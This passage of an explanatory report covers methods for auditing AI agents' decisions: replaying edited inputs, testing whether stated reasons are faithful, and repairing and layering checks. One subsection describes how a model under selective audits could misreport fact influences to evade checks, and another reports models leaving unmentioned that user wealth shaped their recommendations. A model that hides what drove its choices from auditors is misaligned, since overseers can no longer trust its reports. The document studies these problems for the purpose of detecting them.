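Two runs of the version without ratings differ 25.5% of the time, so the corrected change is 57 − (48 + 25.5)/2, or about 20 points. In general, the corrected change equals half the sum of the squared changes in the options' shares, so it also detects a shift from A to C that leaves B's share unchanged.

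This noise occurs in real systems too. Selvam and Ghosh regenerated answers from identical input in 30 groups of cases, and 15% of the decisions on whether to cite a page changed. They estimate that this variation accounted for 45% of the differences between groups when each version ran only once.

### Edits that change more than intended

Hiding the ratings also makes the table shorter and removes a column, and the agent might react to either. The owner can check with other edits:

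- Give every supplier the same rating, which keeps the column but removes its information.
- Exchange A's and B's ratings. If ratings matter, A should gain.
- Hide an unrelated column, such as telephone numbers. If this also cuts B's share sharply, the shorter table is a likely cause.

An edit can also leave traces of the old fact. If the prompt still contains a customer review praising B, the agent can learn much the same thing from it. An edit may also contradict other text in the prompt, for example if it lowers B's rating to two stars but leaves in a description of B as the customers' favourite.

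Changing only one thing is especially hard when rewriting text. Selvam and Ghosh compared web pages written as headings and lists with versions of the same facts in continuous prose. The structured versions received 0.5 more citations per answer on average. However, only 36% of their sentences appeared word for word in the prose, so we can't attribute the difference to layout alone. A further test kept every word and put each sentence on its own line, but the effect wasn't consistent across repeated checks.

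The measured effect of changing a fact depends on how it is edited, so the log should store the exact text before and after the edit. In *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), editing the same facts in other ways barely changed average scores but noticeably changed the estimates for individual facts. An auditor who wants to attribute a decision to one fact should therefore try at least two edits of that fact.

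### Facts that work together

Suppose the owner also tests raising B's price from 96,000 to 100,000, the same as A's. The table gives invented shares for B from 200 runs of each combination.

| | B costs 96,000 | B costs 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings shown | 60% | 12% |
| Ratings hidden | 15% | 5% |

The rating adds 45 points to B's share when B is cheap and 7 points when it isn't. The difference between those effects, 38 points plus or minus 10, is the interaction. The agent mostly chooses B when it is both cheap and highly rated, so the stated reason about price was true but incomplete. The separate effects of hiding the ratings (45 points) and raising the price (48 points) add up to 93 points, more than B's total share, so an auditor can't treat them as portions of one total.

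The opposite pattern is easier to miss. Suppose B also carries a "preferred supplier" badge, and either the badge or the rating is enough to keep its share at 60%. Hiding just one leaves the share unchanged, so two separate replays would suggest that neither fact matters. Their influence shows up only in a replay that hides both.

The number of runs grows quickly when testing every combination of facts. Seven facts, each present or absent, make 128 versions, which require 25,600 runs at 200 runs per version. It takes fewer runs to test the facts one at a time, then test combinations of those that carry similar information. For the supplier, that means hiding the rating, the badge and the reviews together.

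### When a changed fact sends the agent down another path

An agent that fetches its own information may act differently long before it makes its final choice. With the ratings hidden, it might open A's delivery record. The log has no reply for that request because the agent never opened the record in the original run.

*DNative-Twin* (2026) lists three ways to handle a tool during a replay. The program can reuse the recorded reply, query a read-only copy of the real system, or return a prepared reply that imitates the recorded result or failure. In the paper's example of a purchase request, the replay reuses the recorded supplier alert, policy and budget without placing another order. The program records any field it had to substitute as a possible cause of a difference.

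Rerunning only the final answer, with every earlier step frozen, measures the ratings' direct effect on the last choice. It leaves out any influence they had on which records the agent opened. Rerunning the whole task on a read-only copy of the data captures both influences, but the copy must hold the data as it stood on the day of the order. An owner who has such a copy can run both replays. For example, if the ratings add 20 points to B's share in the frozen replay and 45 in the full one, much of their influence comes through the agent's search.

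In NovaFabric, a replay from recorded replies stops with an error as soon as the agent departs from the record. This is safer than inventing a reply, but the stopped runs may not be a random selection. If hiding the ratings leads the agent to request an unrecorded page in 30% of runs, those may be the runs in which it compares suppliers carefully. The owner should report how many runs stopped in each version, and shouldn't calculate shares from the completed runs alone if those numbers differ much.

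### Wealth profiles and expensive recommendations

The largest experiment of this kind, *Et Tu, Brute?* (Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues, 2026), tested 13 models as personal assistants. The models recommended flights, health insurance and doctoral programmes to fictional users in about 325,000 runs. Each user had one of two settings for each of five attributes (finances, employment, health, life events and neighbourhood), which makes 32 profiles. All users made the same requests and had the same 200 options in each field. The assistant could look up a user's attributes or read their email.

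The researchers averaged the prices of the assistant's five recommendations and compared the averages for users with strong and weak finances. They paired each wealthy profile with the poorer one that matched it on the other four attributes, which gave 16 price differences for each model and field. Eight of the 13 models recommended more expensive options to wealthier users in every field with usable data.

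To find the cause, the researchers blocked one attribute at a time. The table shows how much more the recommended flights cost for wealthier users.

| Model | Nothing blocked | Finances blocked | Employment blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $198 | $4 | $224 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $177 | $17 | $197 |
| GPT-5 | $107 | −$11 | $117 |
| GPT-5.5 | $92 | −$1 | $123 |

Blocking access to finances removed nearly all of the difference. Blocking access to employment did not reduce it, and for GPT-5.5 it raised the difference in monthly insurance premiums from $122 to $171. Priyanshu and colleagues suggest that the models then relied more on the remaining signals of wealth. However, the blocked tool returned a notice that access was restricted, and the notice itself may have affected the models.

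#### Reading a fact and acting on it

A log of what the assistant looked up would have been a poor guide to what influenced it. GPT-5-nano read the user's finances in 87% of runs, but changing those finances changed the price of its recommended flights by only $13. Limiting what the assistant could read could also increase the effect. When Gemini 2.5 Flash could open only two emails, it chose both financial ones 97% of the time and the price difference was $175, compared with $91 when it could read the whole inbox.

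#### When the influence is irrational

If a user asks only for "a flight", recommending a more expensive seat to a wealthy person breaks no stated rule and may be welcome, but it does go against a request for the cheapest flight. When asked for the cheapest flight, Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended flights averaging $336 to wealthy users and $128 to poorer ones. The difference was about $20 for both GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.8, so most of Claude's large average difference came from other requests, where its choices were harder to fault. The models rarely disclosed that they had considered anything other than cost. Giving a dollar limit reduced the difference more than asking for the "cheapest" flight did, and brought it close to zero for most capable models, though not for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

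The profiles were extreme and fictional, and nobody bought anything. The News' *AI Chatbots push pricier flights to wealthy users, study finds* reports that the paper has not been peer reviewed, and that OpenAI says the version tested differs from its consumer shopping product. The experiment is strong evidence that wealth changed these models' recommendations, but the dollar amounts may not apply to real customers.

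### Swapping gender and ethnicity

Swapping a fact between two options avoids the gap left by hiding it. Rozado also tested pairs of people who differed in gender and relevant qualifications, then reran the same profiles with the gender labels swapped. Most models chose women slightly more often when selection was desirable, as with a promotion, but their choices were generally close to even when it was undesirable, as with a layoff.

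Removing the gender field reduced the difference but did not eliminate it, probably because the candidates' names still indicated gender. An auditor who hid only that field would have underestimated the influence of gender. The experiment on ethnicity varied both the ethnicity field and the names. Most models showed no significant difference in favourable decisions. All models combined showed a very small difference, which disappeared when the field was removed.

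A label can influence individual decisions even when selection rates are equal. If swapping a gender label moves 10% of decisions towards women and another 10% towards men, the overall shares stay the same, but a fifth of the decisions depend on gender. An auditor should run each pair repeatedly and measure the change within each pair before averaging across pairs.

### Whether stated reasons are faithful

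A faithful reason names the factors that changed the choice. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues warned that a written chain of thought can misrepresent why a model gave its answer. In 2025, Arcuschin and colleagues reported unfaithful reasoning on ordinary prompts, and Matton and colleagues tested whether the reasons models state affect their behaviour. By 2026, the question was more about how faithful models' explanations are. Mayne and colleagues argue that these explanations do help predict models' behaviour, even though models often name the wrong attribute as most important, as in Freedman and Toni's experiment.

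Zhang and colleagues put a number on faithfulness. Five commercial models from the Qwen and DeepSeek families answered questions and rated each fact's influence on the answer from 0 to 1. A program then changed each fact three times and counted how often the answer changed. If pⱼ is the reported influence of fact j, Dⱼ the measured one and m the number of facts, the score is

1 − (1/m) × Σ (pⱼ − Dⱼ)².

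A perfect report scores 1. The average score was 0.97 on school mathematics problems, where it is clear which numbers matter, and 0.46 on yes/no questions that need everyday knowledge.

One example shows how to read a low score. In a job interview, Helen did badly on mathematics questions and John did well. DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered that John was good at mathematics, and it reported these influences:

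| Fact | Reported | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0 | 1 |
| Behaviour | 1.0 | 0 |
| Context | 0.7 | 0 |
| Qualifications | 0 | 1 |
| Wording of the question | 0.1 | 1 |

The squared differences add up to 4.3, so the score is 1 − 4.3/5, or 0.14. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as hidden reliance on gender. But if the edit swapped the two names along with the genders, Helen became the one who did well, and an unbiased model should have changed its answer. In such cases, an auditor should record the model's choice by what the chosen person did, not by name. The measured zero for behaviour is also odd, because swapping who did well should change the answer.

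#### Checking only the reasons the model gives

An auditor with a limited budget might replay only the facts that the model rates as important. In the supplier case, the auditor would change the price but never the ratings. This selective checking could also teach a model to hide influences if its training or selection depended on the audit score. Suppose a fact changes the answer half the time and the program tests it three times. An honest report of 0.5 would lose 0.5 × 0.5 / 3, or 0.083 points, on average when the auditor checks it, because the measurement is noisy. The model could avoid that loss by reporting zero if the auditor never checks facts rated zero.

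Zhang and colleagues calculated the best strategy for an imaginary agent under such an audit. With that strategy, the agent reported zero influence for 37% of all facts even though they mattered. Some of the other facts had no influence, so the agent hid more than 37% of the influential ones. When the auditor reserved 10% of the checks for facts chosen regardless of the report, about 98% of the agent's reports were truthful.

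Real models followed the incentive almost every time when the prompt listed the payoff of each possible report, but they adapted much less when they had to work out the payoffs from a description of the rule. These results give little reason to think that current agents hide influences to escape audits. Reserving some checks for facts the agent doesn't mention is still worthwhile, because an incomplete reason makes the auditor overlook the rating whether the omission is honest or strategic.

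#### Explanations as predictions

A useful explanation should let a reader predict what an edit will do. If "B is cheapest" were the whole reason, hiding the ratings should not change the model's choice. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) applies this test to unexpected behaviour in ordinary tasks. A program searches a model's answers for odd behaviour, and an investigating agent then tests 5 to 15 edits to find the cause, with 30 responses per version. With that many responses, the supplier result would be 45 points plus or minus 22, so the method can reliably detect only large effects.

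Another model then predicted whether an edit would change the behaviour. It did no better with tools that read the first model's internal activity than with the transcript alone. Such tools may still help with other kinds of behaviour, but an owner who can rerun the decision can test the effect of an edit more directly.

### Whether keeping logs improves later decisions

These experiments show that changing one fact can expose influences that a model's stated reason leaves out. None of them compared decisions made with and without regular replay audits, so they do not show that keeping such logs improves an organisation's decisions.

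The closest evidence comes from agents that read their own past results. Xu and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra a history of earlier actions and their scores, then asked it to choose among four ways of collecting data. Swapping scores between actions changed its choices, while moving intact action-score pairs elsewhere in the history did not. In a longer planning task, altered scores led to worse final results even though the agent also received new measurements. A faulty record can therefore harm an agent that learns from it, but these experiments don't measure how much an accurate record helps people audit decisions. Karvonen and colleagues trained models on the outcomes of prompt edits. The models became better at predicting how an edit would change their answers, which is a different skill from choosing well.

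In the supplier case, the log helps only if someone acts on the finding, for instance by removing the ratings from the prompt. To measure the benefit, a company could randomly assign half of its part types to monthly replay audits and repairs, then compare the two halves on the average gap between the expected cost of the chosen supplier and that of the best one. It would also have to count the cost of the audits, since 400 runs to examine one fact in one order may cost more than a small purchase can save.

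## Reducing flawed choices by prompts, tools and training

Hiding the customer ratings cut the share of runs in which the model chose supplier B from 60% to 15%. Leaving the ratings out of the prompt is therefore an easy fix, but it removes only the part of the model's preference for supplier B that came from the ratings. The table lists fixes from the smallest change to the largest.

| Repair | In the supplier case | Flaw it suits | What can still go wrong |
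|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the misleading input | Leave out the customer ratings | An irrelevant fact attracts the model | Something else also attracts it |
| Restructure the decision | Ask for each expected cost before the choice | The model skips a step | The model makes a mistake in a step |
| Add criticism | Another model checks whether the reason supports the choice | The reason doesn't lead to the choice | The reasoning is coherent but wrong |
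| Calculate outside the model | Code works out the costs and picks the lowest | The model weighs correct facts badly | The facts or the goal are wrong |
| Retrain the model | Train on many orders with sound choices | The same pull appears in many tasks | The training misses a flaw or adds one |

### Removing the misleading input

If the owner knows which fact misleads the agent, a program can delete it from every prompt. But an agent that reads emails and web pages will meet misleading sentences that nobody listed in advance. Lyu, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Debiasing Large Language Models for Decision-Making*, have the model look for them itself. Their method, self-adaptive cognitive debiasing, works as follows:

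1. The model splits the prompt into sentences and marks any that could bias the decision.
2. It names the type of bias in the marked sentences.
3. It rewrites the prompt to remove that bias.
4. It checks the new version in the same way, and answers once it finds nothing more to mark.

The researchers tested this on two-choice questions about monetary policy, medical research and law. They added sentences that favoured the wrong answer. One claimed that 70% of all questions had that answer, another that most people chose it, and a third threatened punishment only for wrongly choosing the other option. The table shows average accuracy across the three fields.

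| Method | GPT-3.5, one bias | GPT-3.5, several biases | GPT-4o, one bias | GPT-4o, several biases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased prompt, unchanged | 56% | 8% | 61% | 9% |
| Added warning about bias | 66% | 8% | 71% | 28% |
| One rewrite, without naming the bias | 66% | 37% | 92% | 83% |
| Self-adaptive debiasing | 84% | 78% | 93% | 93% |

A plain warning helped a little against one bias but didn't help GPT-3.5 against several. For GPT-4o with one bias, a single rewrite worked almost as well as the full method. The extra steps helped more when there were several biases or the model was the weaker GPT-3.5. When Lyu and colleagues removed the step that checks for bias, which also ended the repeated rounds, GPT-3.5's accuracy with several biases fell from 78% to 48%. Removing the step that names the bias lowered it from 78% to 68%.

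These scores may overstate how well the method works, because every added sentence suggested the wrong answer. Each question had only two options, so a model that always chose the opposite of what the sentence suggested would score 100%. The main results also include no scores for the original questions without added sentences, so they don't show how much of the lost accuracy the method recovered, or whether it damages prompts that had nothing wrong with them.

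Rewriting a prompt to remove biasing sentences can also remove relevant facts, because some biasing sentences would be relevant if they were true. If 70% of questions did have answer B, that would be a reason to lean towards B. The threat of punishment makes one mistake worse than the other, and so does the 50,000 cost of a late delivery in the supplier case. If a model deleted that cost as a biasing threat, it would remove the fact that makes A the right choice. To prevent this, a program can compare the prompts before and after rewriting and reject any version that changes the goal, the options or their figures.

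### Asking for a rational decision

An owner can also tell the model how to decide, without changing the facts. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026) tested such instructions on twelve models, the newest from 2024. The 16 questions came from classic experiments on human judgment. Ten were about beliefs, such as estimating a probability, and six were about preferences.

In one preference question, a person who has received 1,000 chooses between gaining 500 for sure and a 50% chance of gaining 1,000. In a companion question, the person has received 2,000 and chooses between losing 500 for sure and a 50% chance of losing 1,000. Both questions offer the same final amounts, either 1,500 for certain or an even chance of 1,000 or 2,000. Most people take the sure amount in the first question and the gamble in the second.

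The researchers added one sentence asking the model to think of itself as a rational investor who uses expected utility. This raised the share of rational answers by 4.3 percentage points on preferences and 3.3 on beliefs, though the gain on beliefs was only weakly significant. Asking the model to think of itself as an ordinary retail investor lowered the share by 3.9 points on preferences.

They then tried adding more help to the rational-investor prompt, on three of the preference questions:

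- A four-step procedure told the model to list the possible outcomes, give each a utility, weight it by its probability and add up the results. It did not reduce the biases.
- A summary of common human errors, with an instruction to avoid them, cut rational answers by about 29 points.

Bini and colleagues suggest that the extra information overloaded the models. The summary described how people usually choose, so the models may also have copied those choices. The procedure may have failed simply because the answer format listed the choice before the explanation, so a model that filled in the fields in that order chose before it did any calculation. An owner who restructures a decision should therefore make the model write the calculation first and the choice last.

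Other roles can make choices less consistent. Andrews cites work by Wen (2025) in which assigning a specialist role, such as economist or biotechnology expert, substantially increased violations of GARP, the consistency rule for purchases. An instruction such as "Act as a procurement expert" therefore needs testing before use, like any other change to the prompt.

Restructuring works better when it gives the model specific information to use. In the second clinical study by Yamin and colleagues, including the model's own earlier probability estimate in the decision prompt made its decisions fit its inferred costs more closely. With this change, the model estimates the probability before it decides, whereas a role prompt leaves it to do both at once.

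### Criticism and revision

Even a model that reasons before it answers may write a sound calculation and then choose an option that conflicts with it. A critic can catch this mismatch without knowing the right answer. In the supplier case, the critic could point out that the agent compared prices when the goal was the lowest expected cost. The agent would then answer again.

*RAudit* (Chang and Geng, 2026) tested this kind of criticism. Six models answered school mathematics problems that came with a confident but wrong hint. Another language model, the auditor, checked whether each solution's steps supported its conclusion, without access to the right answer. The original model then revised its answer. The auditor was either polite or firm.

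In one successful case, a model added 20 and 25 to get 45 but answered 50 to match the hint. The firm auditor pointed out the contradiction, and the model changed its answer to 45. In another case, a model correctly calculated that a house cost 9,500 more than the budget. The polite auditor asked whether the hint of 11,403 meant a setup fee was missing, and the model invented one to reach that figure.

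A separate experiment used short stories that could lead a reader to mistake correlation for cause. The table gives the number of changes of each kind in the two experiments.

| Task and tone | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers abandoned | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, polite | 49 | 88 | −39 |
| Mathematics, firm | 46 | 32 | +14 |
| Causal stories, polite | 154 | 100 | +54 |
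| Causal stories, firm | 188 | 149 | +39 |

The firm tone did better on mathematics and worse on the causal stories. Tone may not fully explain the difference in mathematics, because the polite auditor repeated the wrong hint in several of the published examples.

The mathematics results also conflict with other figures in the paper. Chang and Geng report that firm criticism raised every model's accuracy, by 2.6 to 6.4 percentage points. With 500 problems per model, those gains would mean about 124 more correct answers, but the counts show a net gain of 14.

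#### When criticism pays

Criticism can rescue many wrong answers and still lower accuracy, if most answers were right to begin with. Let a be the accuracy before criticism, c the share of wrong answers that the model corrects, and d the share of right answers that it abandons. Then

change in accuracy = (1 − a)c − ad,

and criticism helps only if a is below c / (c + d).

Across both tones of criticism in the mathematics experiment, the models corrected 29% of their wrong answers and abandoned 2.1% of their right ones. At those rates, the break-even starting accuracy, where corrections and losses cancel out, is about 93%. The models started at 94.5%, so criticism slightly lowered their accuracy. On the causal stories with polite criticism, they corrected 25% of their wrong answers and abandoned 19% of their right ones, for a break-even accuracy of 57%. They started at 46%, so criticism could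 raise their accuracy.

Suppose a critic leads the purchasing agent to switch half of its B choices to A, but also 10% of its A choices to B. B's share falls from 60% to 34%, and the average cost per order falls from 104,000 to 102,700. If the same critic reviewed an agent that already chose A 95% of the time, B's share would rise from 5% to 12%. An owner can limit this damage by accepting only revisions that a calculation confirms.

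#### What the critic misses

A language model also graded the answers on the causal stories, and changing the grader reversed the result. Criticism produced a net gain of 93 right answers across both tones when GPT-4o graded the responses, but a net loss of 32 when the stronger GPT-5.2 graded them. An owner who tests a critic should therefore test it on cases whose answers can be checked without another model.

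Critics can also give bad advice, which can lead the model to change something that was correct. In a stricter version of the audit, the auditor named the suspected error and the model had to draw a diagram of causes before it answered. Accuracy rose by 9.7 points for Llama 3.3 and 8.0 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but fell by 2.2 for GPT-4o. About half of the errors the auditor detected remained after revision. In a separate analysis, the auditor was right only a third of the time when it diagnosed selection bias, which arises when the people or cases studied are not typical.

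In 51 causal cases, no amount of criticism led any model to the right answer. Chang and Geng attribute most of these failures to reasoning that was coherent but wrong, so the auditor could not point to a contradiction between the steps and the conclusion. In eight cases, there was no reasoning to check. An auditor would also find no contradiction if the purchasing agent misread B's risk as 2% and then calculated everything else correctly.

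### Letting code make the calculation

When the task has a formula, the model doesn't need to apply it. The owner can split the supplier decision so that the model reads the offers and code does the rest:

1. The model copies each supplier's price and risk of delay into a fixed form, with the sentence that contains each figure.
2. A program checks that the form is complete and that every figure appears in the quoted sentence.
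3. The program calculates price + 50,000 × risk for each supplier, which gives 101,000 for A, 106,000 for B and 104,000 for C.
4. The program selects A and places the order.
5. The model writes a short explanation from the program's figures.

The customer rating can't affect this choice unless it changes what the model copies. The explanation is also more likely to be faithful, because the code chose A for the reason the figures show. The program should place the order itself, because an agent that receives the result as advice can still order from B.

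This design removes errors in arithmetic and in weighing price against delay. Others remain:

- **Misread figures.** If the model copies B's risk as 2%, the program selects B. A misreading of 18% would do no harm, because B wins only if its recorded risk is below 10%.
- **Biased estimates.** If the offers don't state the risks, the model has to estimate them. A model that is drawn to B may estimate its risk at 8%, and the code will then choose B.
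- **A missing goal.** If nobody states the cost of a delay, the model may supply a figure of its own. The program should stop and ask the buyer.
- **A wrong formula.** If the buyer also cares about defects, the code will ignore them in every order.

The calculation uses seven figures: three prices, three risks and the cost of a delay. If the model misreads each figure 1% of the time, independently, 6.8% of orders will contain at least one error. Many of these errors won't change the choice. To catch those that might, the program can calculate how much each figure would have to change for another supplier to win, and send close cases to a person. Extracting the figures twice catches misreadings that vary between runs, but not those the model makes every time.

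None of the experiments on prompts and criticism described here let code make the final choice, so the case for this design rests mainly on logic. Chang and Geng suggest connecting models to external causal reasoners but leave that to future work. A buyer can measure the benefit by running the same past orders through the ordinary prompt, a prompt that asks for the calculation first, and the version with code. Comparing the last two shows what the code adds beyond a clearer procedure.

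A program can also adjust a model's answers after the model gives them. Andrews notes that Chadwick and colleagues (2025) did this to reduce violations of rationality. For the forecaster that gave 60% to both rain and no rain, dividing both figures by 1.2 gives a coherent 50% each. But if the true chance of rain was 90%, the adjustment moved the rain forecast further from the truth. This kind of adjustment adds no information about the weather, whereas the supplier calculation applies a stated goal to stated facts.

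### Retraining the model

Prompts and tools have to be set up for each task. If a model is drawn to the same kind of flawed choice in many tasks, an owner with access to its parameters can instead train it further on selected examples (fine-tuning). What the model learns depends heavily on what the training rewards.

#### Penalties for incoherence

Training adjusts a model to lower a number called the loss. Andrews proposes adding one of the coherence measures to it:

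total loss = ordinary training loss + λ × measure of incoherence.

The weight λ sets how much coherence matters. The sure-loss measure for probabilities and the efficiency index for purchases change gradually, so a small improvement can lower the loss even if the model still breaks the rule. A program can generate as many bets and budgets as the training needs. Andrews also suggests having a second model write new problems based on earlier failures.

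Andrews reports no training run that used these proposed penalties, but he cites related results. Kim and colleagues (2026, not the group behind the leaderboard study) reduced one kind of inconsistency in models' predictions by fine-tuning on a measure of self-consistency. Chandak and colleagues (2025) trained a model on the outcomes of forecasts, and contradictions between its forecasts fell even though the training did not target them.

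The second result is more encouraging for a buyer because it suggests that training a model to be right can also make it more coherent. Training for coherence alone does not reward accuracy. The forecaster that gives 60% to both rain and no rain can remove its penalty by changing to 90% and 10%, or to 10% and 90%, whatever the weather.

#### Imitating a Bayesian model

Bayes' rule specifies how much new evidence should change a probability. A developer can write a program that applies the rule exactly, record its recommendations, and fine-tune a language model to imitate them. Alternatively, the developer can train the model on the true best answers, called oracle answers.

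An invented version of the supplier case shows the difference. The agent buys for customers who don't say what a delay costs them. A delay costs half of them 20,000, which makes B the best choice, and the other half 50,000, which makes A the best. In earlier orders, customers with the low cost picked the cheapest supplier 80% of the time, and the others did so 30% of the time. Each earlier choice of the cheapest supplier therefore multiplies the odds that a customer has the low cost by 0.8/0.3.

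| Cheap choices seen so far | Probability of the low cost | Average cost of a delay | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 35,000 | A |
| 1 | 73% | 28,200 | A |
| 2 | 88% | 23,700 | A |
| 3 | 95% | 21,500 | B |

The Bayesian program switches to B after the third cheap choice, when the average cost of a delay drops below the break-even point of about 22,200. For a customer whose true cost is 20,000, the oracle answer is B from the start, before any evidence supports it. Training on oracle answers therefore gives a model the right choice for each customer but little guidance on how much evidence should change a recommendation.

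Qiu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on the predictions of a Bayesian program. According to Andrews, the models failed to apply Bayes' rule correctly before training, improved dramatically afterwards, and also improved on new tasks. This last result matters because a model that had only memorised the program's answers should not improve on tasks it had never seen.

*Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) examines the internal workings of a model trained in this way. The researchers found quantities from Bayes' rule encoded in its middle layers, and the model partly used the encoded belief when it made a recommendation. A model trained on oracle answers differed both in its beliefs and in whether it used them. Swapping beliefs between the two models transferred part of the Bayesian model's advantage. The training therefore changed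 more than the wording of the answers.

#### Equal answers to equivalent prompts

Developers can also train a model to give the same answer when only the wording changes. In the prompt ensemble described earlier, the agent chose B in 60% of runs with the direct prompt and 12% with the prompt that asked for a calculation first. A simple penalty is the squared difference between those shares:

(0.60 − 0.12)² = 0.23.

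The penalty falls to zero whenever the two shares are equal, whether both are 12%, 60% or 100%. To favor agreement at a low share, the developer can add the average extra cost of the agent's choices to the loss. That extra cost is 600 per order when both shares are 12%, 3,000 when both are 60%, and 5,000 when both are 100%.

Andrews's proposed coherence penalties would also discourage choices that change with the wording if each batch included paraphrases, as he advises. He cites Pres and colleagues (2026), who propose training models directly for consistency across related inputs. Neither proposal establishes how large the gains would be or whether they would extend to wordings outside the training set.

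#### Side effects

Ordinary training may create some flawed preferences. Bini and colleagues found that larger and newer models gave more rational answers to questions about beliefs, but more human-like and less rational answers to questions about preferences. Most of Gemini 1.5 Pro's answers to each of the ten belief questions were rational, but on five of the six preference questions, most of its answers followed the typical human pattern. The researchers suspect, but did not test, that training on human feedback contributes to this because it rewards answers that people like. Developers have reason to measure preferences and beliefs separately after any retraining, since one can get worse while the other improves.

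### Whether a repair only hides the flaw

An agent can pass the test that exposed its flaw without learning to compare expected costs. It may now make the same wrong choice every time, or it may have learned a shortcut that works only on the tested cases. The table gives invented rates of wrong choices after several possible repairs. In the last column, a delay costs 10,000 instead of 50,000, which makes B the right choice.

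| What the agent now does | Tested wording, A right | New wording, A right | Tested wording, B right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as before the repair | 60% | 60% | 40% |
| Compares expected costs | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Always picks B | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Compares costs only in the tested wording | 5% | 60% | 5% |
| Avoids the cheapest supplier | 5% | 5% | 95% |

The agent that always picks B would pass a check for equal answers across the two wordings, and the agent that avoids the cheapest supplier would pass the original test. Only the agent that compares expected costs does well in all three columns. To distinguish it from the others, an owner needs to test both new wordings and orders with a different right answer.

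The published repairs differ in how well they answer this objection. It applies to self-adaptive debiasing, because a model that distrusted every hint would have scored just as high. A fair test would include hints that point to the right answer and prompts without any hint. In the preference questions, the rational-investor role prompt raised the share of rational answers by only 4.3 percentage points, while the share that models labelled as analytical rose by 11.4. Judging the prompt by how analytical the answers seemed would therefore overestimate its effect.

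Training a language model to imitate a Bayesian model has the strongest case, because the gains carried over to new tasks and the trained model partly used the beliefs it had acquired. But the training covered inference from limited evidence. A purchasing agent that has exact prices and risks but ignores the risks has a different flaw, which the calculation in code addresses more directly.

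## Combining the checks and judging whether they work

A repaired agent still needs checking, because other flaws may remain. An owner can combine test cases, repeated prompts, panels and replays, but each check costs money and raises false alarms. An extra check is worth adding only if it catches flaws the others miss.

### A working order

| Step | Choice to make | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
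| 1. Set the standard | Which written rule makes a choice wrong | Whether the task has an answer key, a goal with figures, or only related menus to compare |
| 2. Test before use | Which flaws to build into test cases | What each flaw would cost, and how easily it could arise |
| 3. Check every decision cheaply | Which one or two checks to run | How many flaws each check finds per flag at the real rate of flaws |
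| 4. Check some decisions thoroughly | Which decisions go to a person or a large panel | The loss from a wrong choice, whether anyone can reverse it, and how many hours reviewers have |
| 5. Replay logged cases | Which decisions and which facts | Where earlier steps confirmed a flaw, plus a random sample |
| 6. Repair | The smallest change that removes the cause | What the replays identified as the cause |
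| 7. Retest | Which cases to use | Whether anyone used them to make the repair |

None of the studies in this section follows one set of decisions through all seven steps, so this order is an inference. The standard comes first because nobody can count flaws without one. Replay comes before repair because the owner needs to know what caused a flaw before fixing it. If the agent fails many test cases in step 2, the owner should repair it before giving it real decisions.

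### What a flag is worth

Suppose an agent places 1,000 orders with suppliers, and 50 of them are flawed. No program can calculate the right supplier, because the risks of delay have to be estimated from written reports. But a program can look for warning signs, such as a missing delivery record. Suppose this rule check catches 60% of flawed orders and wrongly flags 10% of sound ones. It then flags 30 flawed orders and 95 sound ones.

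Only 24% of those 125 flags are right. If b is the share of decisions that are flawed (the base rate), c the catch rate and f the false-alarm rate, then

share of flags that are right = bc / [bc + (1 − b)f].

The same check would be right in 86% of its flags on a test set in which half the orders are flawed. That figure would be lower at work, where fewer orders are flawed. *HALLMARK* (2026) shows how large the drop can be for language models that look for invented citations. If 2% of citations are invented, about one in 6 flags is right for the most precise model and one in 39 for the least precise.

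### Adding another check

A judge, a language model that reads each order's record, then examines the 875 orders the rule check did not flag. Like the rule check, it has a 60% catch rate and a 10% false-alarm rate.

| Checks in use | Flawed orders caught | False alarms | Flawed orders missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule check | 30 | 95 | 20 |
| Rule check and judge, independent misses | 42 | about 180 | 8 |
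| Rule check and judge, identical misses | 30 | about 180 | 20 |

Even if the judge's misses are independent of the rule check's, only 12% of its flags are correct, because the rule check has already removed most of the flawed orders. If the judge misses every flaw that the rule check missed, it adds about 85 flags, all of them wrong. Reviewing 85 of the remaining orders at random would find about two flawed ones.

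### Measuring the overlap with planted flaws

Planted flaws are errors that a tester deliberately puts into sound decisions. To measure overlap, a tester would take these steps:

1. Collect past decisions that careful reviewers have confirmed as sound.
2. Copy each one and introduce a single flaw, such as a wrong supplier with a convincing reason.
3. Make another copy with a harmless edit, such as a different order of fields, to see whether the checks react to any change at all.
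4. Run every check on every version, even when another check has already flagged it.
5. Count the flaws that both checks caught, that only one caught, and that neither caught.

These invented counts come from 200 planted flaws:

| | Judge catches | Judge misses |
|---|---|---|
| Rule check catches | 100 | 20 |
| Rule check misses | 20 | 60 |

Each check catches 60% of the flaws, but the judge catches only 20 of the 80 that the rule check misses, or 25% plus or minus 9 points. Together they catch 70%, so they should find about 35 of the 50 flawed orders.

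*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) uses a single number for shared error, called error consistency:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

The two checks agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happened 160 times out of 200, or 0.80. Independent checks would agree 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52 of the time, so κ is 0.58. κ is about 0 for independent checks and 1 for checks that always succeed and fail together.

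Repeating a check also helps less when the runs tend to miss the same flaws. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) assumes that each flaw has its own chance of slipping past a check. The flaws that survive several checks are mostly the ones likely to slip past, so each new check catches a smaller share of those that remain. If the counts above came from two runs of one judge, then by Han's simplest formula a third run would catch about 16% of the remaining flaws and a fourth about 12%, whereas independent runs would catch 60% each time.

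Extra checks can also reject too many sound decisions. In one of Han's numerical examples, half the answers are right before any check. Among answers that pass every check, 79% are right after five checks, but only 62% after 20. By then, the remaining wrong answers pass nearly every time, while each further check still rejects some right answers. Han has tested the formulas behind this example only on simulated data.

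#### Making planted flaws a fair test

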